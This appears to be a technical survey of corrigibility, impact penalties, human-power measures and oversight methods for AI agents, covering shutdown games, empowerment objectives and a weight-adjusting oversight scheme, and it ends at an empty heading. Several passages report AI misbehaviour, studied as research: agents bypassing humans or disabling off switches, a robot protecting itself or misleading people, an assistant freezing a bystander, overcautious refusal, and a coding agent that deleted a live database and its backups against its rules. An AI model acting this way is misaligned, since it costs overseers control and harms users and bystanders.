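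*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets the human and the robot see different things. A robot with evidence that its plan is safe may expect a human without that evidence to stop it by mistake, and so may bypass the human even though they want the same outcome. Giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait. Nayebi extends this game with messages from the robot to the human. The new objective rewards waiting itself, so the robot no longer needs a reason to trust the human's decision.

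### Five parts and their weights

The agent's score has five parts, from the highest rank to the lowest.

- **Deference** ($U_1$) is 1 if the agent waits for the human's answer, and −1 if it acts without one or switches itself off.
- **Switch access** ($U_2$) subtracts any change the agent causes in the probability that the off switch works.
- **Truthfulness** ($U_3$) is 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise. Silence counts as truthful.
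- **Low impact** ($U_4$) subtracts a penalty between 0 and 1, based on attainable utility preservation.
- **Task reward** ($U_5$) is the ordinary value of the outcome, between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximizes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, with $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$. The weights must also satisfy three conditions:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

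where $c$ is the smallest impact penalty above zero that can occur. If $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the weights 50, 40, 30, 25 and 1 meet all three. The table compares the worst score of an agent that respects a part with the best score of one that violates it.

| Part | Worst score if respected | Best score if violated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 50 − 30 − 25 − 1 = −6 | −50 + 30 + 1 = −19 | 13 |
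| Truthfulness | 50 + 30 − 25 − 1 = 54 | 50 − 30 + 1 = 21 | 33 |
| Low impact | 50 + 30 − 1 = 79 | 50 + 30 − 2.5 + 1 = 78.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that bypasses the human and does everything else perfectly still scores less than one that waits but lies, fails at its task and has the greatest possible impact. Switch access has no row because the model assumes that waiting never affects the switch. The ranking works only because each part of the score has a limited range. If the task could add 100 points, an agent that bypassed the human could score 80.

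### Measuring impact without seeing everything

The original penalty compares what the agent could achieve from two known states. Nayebi's agent cannot see the whole state, so it has a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in. Let $b'$ be its belief after its move and the human's reply, and $b_\varnothing$ its prediction if it had done nothing at that step. With $k$ auxiliary goals $u_i$, each scoring states from 0 to 1, the penalty is

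$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_\varnothing}[u_i(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b'}[u_i(s)]\,\right|.$$

Suppose one goal is to keep a vase intact and another is to keep the off switch working. The agent thinks the vase has a 90% chance of surviving if the agent does nothing and a 60% chance if the agent reaches past it. If reaching doesn't affect the switch, the penalty is the average change across the two goals, (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15.

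Nayebi also suggests a goal that scores whether the five parts of the agent's objective and their weights are unchanged, which discourages tampering with them. The July 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumed that the world doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so the agent would have been penalized for changes that other people made. The published version lets the world change even when the agent does nothing.

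The new formula doesn't require optimal Q-values, but it measures future options only if the designer chooses goals that measure them, such as whether shutdown is still reachable. It can also count learning as impact. If the human's reply reveals that the vase was already broken, the agent's estimate drops and it is penalized for damage it didn't cause.

### The guarantee for one round

Nayebi proves that under these conditions every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, keeps its impact penalty at zero, and does as well at the task as those limits allow. This holds however badly the human judges and whatever each side can see, because the reward for waiting does not depend on the human's answer. The result follows largely from the design, since the agent gets most of its score for waiting.

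Waiting for human approval does not make an agent useful. If a careless human approves every plan, an obedient agent does harm when the plan is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1. Nayebi proves that the agent's work has nonnegative expected value if the human always stops plans that look worse than shutdown and immediate shutdown is harmless on average.

The proof of truthfulness has a gap. It replaces each false statement with a true one, but an agent that cannot see the whole state cannot always tell which of its statements are false. Suppose it is 99% sure of a statement. With the weights above, making the statement loses an expected 0.6 compared with silence (a 1% chance of losing 60), but the gain in task reward can be worth up to 2. The agent may therefore speak, and one such statement in a hundred will be false. Deference does not have this problem, because the agent knows whether it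 is waiting.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours a stricter ranking, in which no amount of a lower good can offset any loss of a higher one. That would close the gap, but an agent that gave up any amount of task reward for a slightly better chance of being truthful might rarely say anything.

Nayebi motivates the ranking with a proof that no single stream of reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every world of a certain kind. In these worlds, the agent can rewrite its reward to give more than twice any genuine reward. But the ranked objective is also a single weighted sum, so splitting it into parts is not enough to avoid this result. The game avoids the problem because it has no such action.

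### Errors in learning and planning

A real agent would have to learn the five parts and would plan imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest difference anywhere between the learned objective and the true one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}$ the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy. For one round, the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or has any impact is at most

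$$\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right),$$

where the $\Delta$s are the three margins in the table. Their reciprocals add up to about 2.1, almost all of it from the small margin for low impact. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% with perfect planning, the learned objective must never be wrong by more than about 0.0012. Scores in the example range from −146 to 81, so this is an accuracy of about one part in 200,000. Wider gaps between the weights would relax the requirement, but by less than a factor of ten if the smallest penalty stays at 0.1.

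The paper's abstract describes the allowed learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the worst-case error. A learned objective that is wrong by 50 in one history out of a million has a mean-squared error of only 0.0025, but an agent that searches for high scores may find that history.

### Many rounds

The multi-step theorem covers $T$ rounds with a discount factor $\gamma$. It assumes that any agents the first one creates inherit its objective exactly. The probability of a failure in any round is at most

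$$\left(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j - \varepsilon_0}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}.$$

Here $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$, or 146 in the example. The term $\varepsilon_0$ accounts for the possible benefit of a violation in later rounds, and every margin must be larger than $\varepsilon_0$.

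Few agents meet this requirement. Combined with the ranking of the weights, it forces $\gamma$ below 1/11, even if the smallest impact penalty is 1 and the task has almost no weight. If the smallest penalty is 0.1, the limit is about 0.01. At a $\gamma$ of 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. Turner and colleagues' gridworld agents used 0.996. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 in an appendix, because the calculation there omits how far raising one weight forces up the others. For agents above the limit, Nayebi recommends clipping rewards. Clipping the task reward cannot help, since the limit of 1/11 already treats it as negligible, and clipping the safety parts of the objective would shrink the margins too.

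A tighter proof might remove much of this restriction. If an agent can get the maximum safety score in every later round whether or not it misbehaves now, then all it can gain by misbehaving is task reward. With $\gamma = 0.996$ and the example's task weight, that gain is at most 498, and a designer could choose larger margins.

The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the last factor is about 168,000 after five rounds. A nearly optimal agent can commit late violations almost freely because they have so little effect on the discounted total. An agent can still be safe when the bound is loose. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) reports that the guarantee for its method, which filters out risky actions, can become meaningless over long periods even when observed safety remains high.

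Two other guarantees are also weak. Nayebi represents gradual loss of human control as a meter from 0 to 1, and shows that if the agent commits no failures, the chance of the meter passing a level $x$ is at most $e^{-x^2/(2T)}$. With $T = 10$ rounds and $x = 0.9$, this bound is 96%. The guarantee that the agent is beneficial over many rounds requires every safe round to be worth at least $B$, which is also the most any round can be worth. Every safe round must therefore be worth exactly $B$, and in that case the formula allows no error.

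### Agents that someone has modified

An attacker might overwrite the five parts of the objective. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof takes any computer program and builds an agent that runs it, then violates corrigibility if the program finishes. A checker that worked on every agent could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever finish, and no program can do that.

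A checker can do more if it looks only at the first $H$ steps. It runs the agent repeatedly in a simulator, adds random noise to the results to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the measured violation rate is below one in four. This takes a manageable amount of computation and reveals only whether the agent passed. But Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation, and this test would usually pass an agent that commits a violation in one run out of ten. Even without the noise, a 95% chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a thousand runs requires about 3,000 runs. In a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi recommended repeated audits in place of a general safety filter.

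### What the impact penalty still gets wrong

The ranking helps most with shutdown. In the Correction gridworld, an agent using attainable utility preservation left the off switch alone only when the penalty weight was suitable and the agent predicted far enough ahead. Nayebi's agent leaves the switch alone because deference outranks everything else, so the impact penalty mainly has to limit other side effects. The human can also refuse a plan that would cause damage. However, the agent has to ask before every action, and a person who approves hundreds of requests may stop reading them.

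Low impact also outranks the task, which can make the agent too cautious to be useful. In the example, a plan with an impact penalty of 0.1 loses 2.5 points, and the task reward can offset at most 2. If a refusal has no penalty, the agent's best choice is a truthful message that gets its own plan refused. This problem doesn't appear in the proof because the proof rests on the assumption that a message with no impact penalty is always available. The ratio of the two weights serves as $\lambda$, and the conditions prevent the designer from lowering it to make the agent more useful.

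The published paper offers two adjustments for cases where the smallest penalty is tiny, which can happen when beliefs vary continuously. One rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed amount, which makes the agent even more cautious. The other ignores penalties below a threshold. This would let the agent do useful work, but a penalty just over the threshold again has almost no effect, and the agent could do serious damage through many small steps.

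The penalty keeps the stepwise default, so it can still miss delayed damage and penalize a driver for steering around a bend. Here no permitted task weight could outweigh the penalty for steering. The framework assumes that helper agents inherit the objective, but this assumption does not cover a person whom the agent persuades to act for it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because people might want it to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Nayebi's agent, by contrast, loses points for switching itself off. Nayebi also says the impact penalty covers any change the agent causes in the chance that someone presses the switch, which would discourage even a truthful warning. The formula for that auxiliary goal is more lenient, since it counts only whether people could shut the agent down, not whether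 they are likely to.

### Training the parts

The paper reports no experiments. Its July 2025 version called the framework "implementable" and proposed a signal for each part of the objective in a language model. The signals included the probability of a stop token for deference, fact-checking against retrieved documents for truthfulness, and distances between the model's internal representations for impact. Such a distance shows that something changed, but not whether the agent or anyone else lost an option. That version also said that the truthfulness and impact signals worked for chats of about 4,000 tokens but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. The published version no longer calls the framework "implementable" and says that the results are not a ready-to-use solution for current language models.

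Other researchers have worked on training under a fixed order of priorities. *LPPG-RL* (2025) looks for policy updates that respect the higher-priority objectives before it improves the lower ones, so the designer does not have to find weights with the right gaps. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) trains language models with a primary objective and auxiliary ones, including a setting that ranks safety above helpfulness. These methods could help enforce a ranking, but they still need an accurate score for each objective, and nobody has yet shown how to learn an impact score as precise as Nayebi's theorems require.

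## Preserving people's options

An agent that keeps random goals achievable for itself may still leave people unable to achieve them. When a reader pointed this out, Turner agreed and gave it as a reason to want corrigibility too. If an agent preserves its own options and lets people direct it, it should in effect preserve their options as well. But this helps only the people who can direct the agent, which can still remove the options of a neighbour or a passer-by without losing any of its own. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure what other people can still achieve and to build that measure into the agent's objective.

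### Rewards for other people's prospects

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues imagine an agent that finishes its task before others act in the same world. At every step it earns its primary reward multiplied by a weight $\alpha_1$. When it reaches a final state $s'$, it also earns

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s').$$

Each $V$ is a value function that somebody in that world might have, $P(V)$ is its probability, and $V(s')$ is the reward that person can expect from $s'$ onwards. The researchers call the two weights caring coefficients. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the agent ignores everyone else. The future-task reward has a similar form, but its value functions describe only what the agent could do, while the ones here can describe people with different abilities.

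One test of the idea used a grid world modelled on Minecraft, where two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. In one experiment, with $\alpha_1 = 1$, both agents acted at the same time, and the first earned a share $\alpha_2$ of the second's reward.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
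| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent leaves with the key, it saves one point and the second agent loses 90, so even a very small weight makes the first agent return the key. With a weight above 1, the first agent lets the other use the key first, which shifts eight points between them without raising the total. When the agents acted one after the other, a high weight made the first agent carry extra materials to the factory, although the second could have fetched them just as efficiently.

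Summing the agents' value functions can favour the majority. In one example, several agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. If it maximizes the average value, it leaves the doll near most of the others. If it maximizes the worst case, it leaves the doll where the agent furthest from it has the shortest possible walk. If it is penalized for reducing anyone's prospects below their starting level and gets no credit for improving them, it leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

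Helping one person can also restrict another. Suppose Alice loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through her garden, which lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that gives Alice a weight of 1 walks around the garden, but if the weight is 10, it gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too.

The method needs a realistic distribution over other people's value functions, and the researchers do not say how to obtain one. It also adds up rewards that different people may measure on very different scales. An agent that expects a low final reward may put off finishing its task, though the researchers prove this cannot happen if every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting. A negative caring coefficient would make the agent harm people deliberately.

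*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that replaces the value functions with a list of things others may want to do. The agent gets more reward if others can still start those activities in the state it leaves behind. For example, a robot chef in a shared kitchen would leave some milk for the next cook. The weight $\alpha_2$ then roughly sets how much reward the agent will give up to keep an activity possible.

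### Counting the outcomes a person can bring about

Empowerment measures how much control someone has without asking what they want. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors later register. If the agent can observe the whole state, this is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

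The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is the number of bits of information that the resulting state $S'$ gives about the action $A$. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct results its actions can produce. A person facing four doors to four different rooms has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, the person has $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, and if only one door opens, 0 bits. Unreliable controls also reduce empowerment. Two buttons that each produce the other's result 10% of the time give 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if they always work.

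Penalizing an agent for any fall in a person's empowerment would miss cases where the agent replaces one option with another. Suppose the agent bricks up the library and opens a door to the cellar. The person can still reach four rooms, so empowerment stays at 2 bits. Relative reachability would count the library as lost. Krakovna and colleagues made this point about an agent's own empowerment, using the example of an agent that swaps the sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase. They added that maximizing empowerment would encourage interference, and that they did not know how to define a version that avoids it.

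Maximizing a person's empowerment can also give them control over things that don't matter to them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can offer a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The first has seven switches, which affect none of the person's four possible goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person attain one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes empowerment offers the switches, so the person can't attain any goal.

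*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the same objection more generally. Empowerment is not tied to any reward, so a fall in it does not show what people can still attain by their own standards. The paper also criticizes Turner's definition of power because a state that gives someone large rewards whatever they do counts as high-power.

### A person's power over many goals

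*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed an objective based on how many goals people can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) revised that objective and derived most of its form from axioms. The formulas below come from the revised version.

The robot does not try to find out what anyone wants. It starts with a model of the world, a wide range of goals that each person might have, and a model of how a person would behave if they had a given goal. A goal $g$ is a set of states. The ability of person $h$ to attain $g$ from state $s$ is

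$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g, \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g, \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\left[C_h^{g}(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the probability that the person reaches the goal if they try, discounted for delay. The calculation uses the model of human behaviour, so a goal that a person would probably fail to reach counts for little, even if a perfect planner could reach it.

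The person's individual power, in bits, combines these abilities:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Someone who can attain any one of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits. Raising the probability of attaining each goal to an exponent $\zeta$ above 1 favours reliable options. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, is worth $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits.

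The room with two vases shows how measuring people's options differs from measuring the agent's own. Suppose a person in the room can break vases and switch the agent off. The person can still break vases once the agent is off, so the example now needs eight states, one for each combination of the two vases and the switch. Each state is a possible goal, and the calculation ignores delays and mistakes.

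| Situation | States the person can reach | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both vases are intact and the switch works | 8 | 3 |
| The agent has broken one vase | 4 | 2 |
| The agent has broken both vases | 2 | 1 |
| The agent has disabled the off switch | 4 | 2 |
| The agent, while running, stops the person from breaking either vase | 5 | 2.32 |
| The person has switched the agent off | 4 | 2 |

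Relative reachability gave no penalty for blocking the person. Under this measure, blocking lowers the person's power from 3 bits to 2.32. The loss is fairly small because the person can still switch the agent off and then break the vases. If a helper robot does the blocking and carries on after the agent is off, the person has only 1 bit. The agent therefore can't evade the measure by building a helper, as long as it can predict what the helper will do. However, disabling the switch removes only as much power as breaking one vase.

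### From one person to everyone

The robot next combines the power of everyone affected:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

This gives the most weight to the people with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each and $\xi = 1$, the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, so $P = 0$. If one of them loses that bit while the other rises to 10 bits, the sum becomes $1 + \tfrac{1}{1024}$ and $P$ falls slightly below 0. $P$ stays below 0 no matter how many bits the second person gains, so no gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

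This protection weakens as more people gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that it holds against gains to $k$ others, who also start with 1 bit each, if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, two people who each rise above 2 bits can outweigh a third person's loss. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20.

Long-term power takes two steps. For each course the future might take, the robot adds up how disempowered people would be at each moment, with a discount factor $\gamma_r$:

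$$D = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}.$$

It then averages over the possible futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[D^{\rho}\right].$$

The positive parameters $\eta$ and $\rho$ make the robot averse to periods of low power and to uncertainty. For a single person at a single moment, with all the parameters set to 1, a guaranteed 2 bits of power gives $L = 2$, but an even chance of 1 bit or 3 bits gives only 1.68.

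The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the long-term power the action leads to, with the same aversion to risk. It therefore favors actions that lead to more power but does not always choose the best one. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that leads to one more bit of long-term power is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Heitzig and Potham prefer this soft maximization because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the measure might sacrifice them.

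### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Suppose the robot decides how many options to offer someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. Each option leads to a different goal, and the person is $e^{\beta_h}$ times as likely to choose the right option as any particular wrong one. The person's power is highest with about

$$k^{*} \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

options. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best number is six. The person then gets what they want 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed only 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as it could.

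The robot also asks for confirmation when a mistaken order is likely enough. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the 2026 paper finds that the robot should ask once before acting. It then carries out a mistaken order about 1% of the time. In the 2025 version, the robot asked twice, because the older formula left out the delay from a successful round of questions.

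An agent that tries to preserve a person's options may still disable its off switch if it thinks the person is likely to use it soon. Suppose that in the room with two vases, the agent's help gives the person one more bit. With a working switch, the person has 4 bits until they use it and 2 bits afterwards. If the agent disables the switch, the person has 3 bits permanently. Heitzig and Potham find that, for most parameter values, their robot would disable a button that destroys it. It would usually leave a pause button working, unless it expected people to use the buttons too often or considered its own help too valuable.

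### What changed between the versions

In the 2025 version, the robot worked out people's behaviour itself. It assumed that they acted partly from habit and otherwise expected the robot to take the worst action it had not ruled out. This gave the robot a reason to make commitments. If it offers two unlabelled buttons for two tasks, the person can only guess which to press and, with $\zeta = 2$, has −1 bit of power. Doing one of the tasks without asking gives 0 bits. Labelling the buttons and keeping to the labels gives up to 1 bit.

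The revised version takes the model of human behaviour as given, but the robot still has reason to commit itself. It also requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so individual power can't be negative. For the population as a whole, the 2025 formula is equivalent to the revised one with $\rho = 1$. The new parameter lets designers set the aversion to uncertainty separately.

Only the 2025 paper reports an experiment. A locked door separated a person from a goal that the robot did not know, and the robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce help without any information about what the person wants. But the experiment had only one person in a very small world, so it did not test how the robot would divide power between people.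 The 2026 paper leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

### Bystanders

An assistant that serves one person may take options away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a 5-by-5 grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals that keep moving, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to help the user and gets no reward when the bystander succeeds.

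The researchers measured how much information the bystander's actions carry about its position three steps later. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of this quantity when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The bystander's disempowerment is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

where $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy, here an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which $D_B$ was positive, for assistants trained to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

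| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made a significant difference only for the two most capable assistants. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the version that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly while the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The version that maximized empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

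Weaker assistants caused harm in other ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The reference policy is a random assistant, which sometimes moves boxes out of the way by accident. Some of the measured disempowerment is therefore a failure to help, and a comparison with an assistant that did nothing might give lower rates.

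As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 106 other layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The researchers weighted the user and the bystander equally but know of no correct way to set the weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

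### A limit that reward cannot outbid

A penalty for harming someone won't deter an agent if the harm brings a large enough reward. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Csaba Balogh, November 2026) uses a constraint instead. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child.

The agent grades each action from 0 to 1 by the worst harm to another person that could follow, assuming the agent acts as well as it can afterwards. Higher grades mean less harm. The agent may choose only among actions with a grade of at least ½ or, if there are none, those with the highest grade. It uses its own reward only to choose between permitted actions, so no amount of reward can make a forbidden action worthwhile. A fixed penalty would work as well if the agent's possible reward had a known limit.

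For example, a person needs water within two steps, but the water is poisoned. If the agent does its own task first, nobody suffers immediately, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it. That action therefore gets 0.2, the grade for leaving somebody without water. Giving the person the poisoned water gets 0. Replacing the water gets 1 and is the only permitted action.

Balogh trained small networks to predict such grades and protected the required judgements during later learning. In an experiment that involved serving water and speaking to people, the networks caused no avoidable harm across 486 episodes and completed all 270 speech episodes without saying anything harmful. These worlds were finite, and Balogh supplied the list of harms and an accurate description of each situation. The constraint protects people's future only against the listed harms, whereas measures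 of human power are meant to cover goals that nobody has listed.

### Power, welfare and the scope of action

More power does not always make a person better off. Someone trying to give up smoking, for example, may want a friend to lock the cigarettes away, which removes an option. Some harms, such as temporary pain, may also leave a person's power unchanged. Heitzig and Potham's measure treats all goals in its list alike, so the ability to get clean water counts no more than the ability to rearrange some pebbles. The choice of goals therefore has a large effect on what the robot does. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, but the robot would then have to learn what people want, which the method was meant to avoid.

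The considerate agent's value functions can include pain, but using them brings back the problem of comparing rewards between people. Measures of power are easier to compare because each ability lies between 0 and 1, so they are more useful for detecting that somebody has lost control than for deciding what would be good for that person.

An agent that tries to increase human power has a reason to act wherever it can. An agent can satisfy an impact penalty by doing nothing, but the robot in the key experiment scored better by opening a door nobody had asked it to open. On a larger scale, the same objective could lead a robot to redistribute resources among people. Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot would also protect its own existence, and that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It could become more powerful than the people it serves,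 for instance by making discoveries that only it understands. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that maximizing human power is safe by itself.

Heitzig and Potham mention that the measure could also serve as a more modest limit on an agent that has some other task. The agent would have to keep long-term human power from falling, but would not have to increase it. They warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy. People also lose power for reasons unrelated to the agent, and under a strict limit the agent would have to step in each time. The designer could instead count only losses relative to a default in which the agent does nothing, but would then face the problems that defaults cause for impact penalties.

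## Option preservation in language-model agents

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, it was doing a routine task in a staging environment, which developers use for testing. It came across a mismatched credential. In a later explanation, which Mallett (2026) quotes in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, it said it had deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. The company's backups were on the same volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that the hosting provider's interface let one call erase the database and backups without confirmation.

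PocketOS was down for 30 hours. Mallett reports that the company recovered its data two days later, while TechSpot describes it rebuilding what it could by hand. The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had broken a rule against destructive or irreversible actions without permission. The written rule did not prevent the deletion. A penalty for lost options might have, but nobody can compute the gridworld penalties exactly for an agent like this one.

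### Why exact Q-values are unavailable

Attainable utility preservation needs optimal Q-values, which an agent in a gridworld can learn by trying every action in every state many times. A coding agent's actions are pieces of text, and the state of its world includes every file, database record and running program within its reach, so it rarely meets the same state twice. Nobody has written reward functions for its auxiliary goals. It usually has no simulator either, so it would have to delete a database to learn how doing so affects its options.

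### Calibrated Collective Oversight

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati proposed replacing the Q-values with scores from several evaluators, which they call overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a hand-written safety check or anything else that scores each proposed action. The method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, works while the agent is running, without retraining it. At each step $t$, the following happens.

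1. The agent proposes some actions and gives each a utility $U(s,a)$. The list always includes a default action $a_0(s)$, such as doing nothing or referring the decision to a person.
2. Each of the $N$ overseers gives every proposed action a score $q_i(s,a)$.
3. The system adds up how far each action's scores are from the default's:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0(s)) \right|.$$

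4. It takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$, and chooses the default if there is a tie.
5. It observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which measures how bad the result was, and adjusts the penalty weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose two overseers score harm and honesty out of 10. The default gets 8 and 9, and a more useful action gets 5 and 9, so the action's penalty is 3. If the action's utility is 7 and the default's is 4, the system takes the action only when the penalty weight λ is below 1.

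With a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.10, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. A safe step lowers it by 0.01, so λ ends up where it started if one step in ten is a violation. If violations are more frequent, λ rises until the agent chooses the default more often. The designer therefore sets a tolerable rate of harm instead of tuning λ by hand.

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss. Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight large enough that the agent chooses the default in every state. Such a weight exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite and every other action has a penalty above zero. If the default never causes a loss and $\lambda_0$ is at most $\bar\lambda + \eta$, then after steps 0 to $t$

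$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t} \ell_k \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

Adding up all the changes to λ shows that the average loss equals $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1} - \lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$. The weight λ never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$, because once it reaches $\bar\lambda$ the agent takes the default, there is no loss, and λ falls. Putting that maximum into the equation gives the bound. The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary.

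If λ starts at 0 and $\bar\lambda$ is 0.6, the settings above guarantee an average loss of at most 17% after 100 steps and 10.7% after 1,000. As written, the rule can push λ below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the default. A designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, without weakening the bound.

### Results in text games

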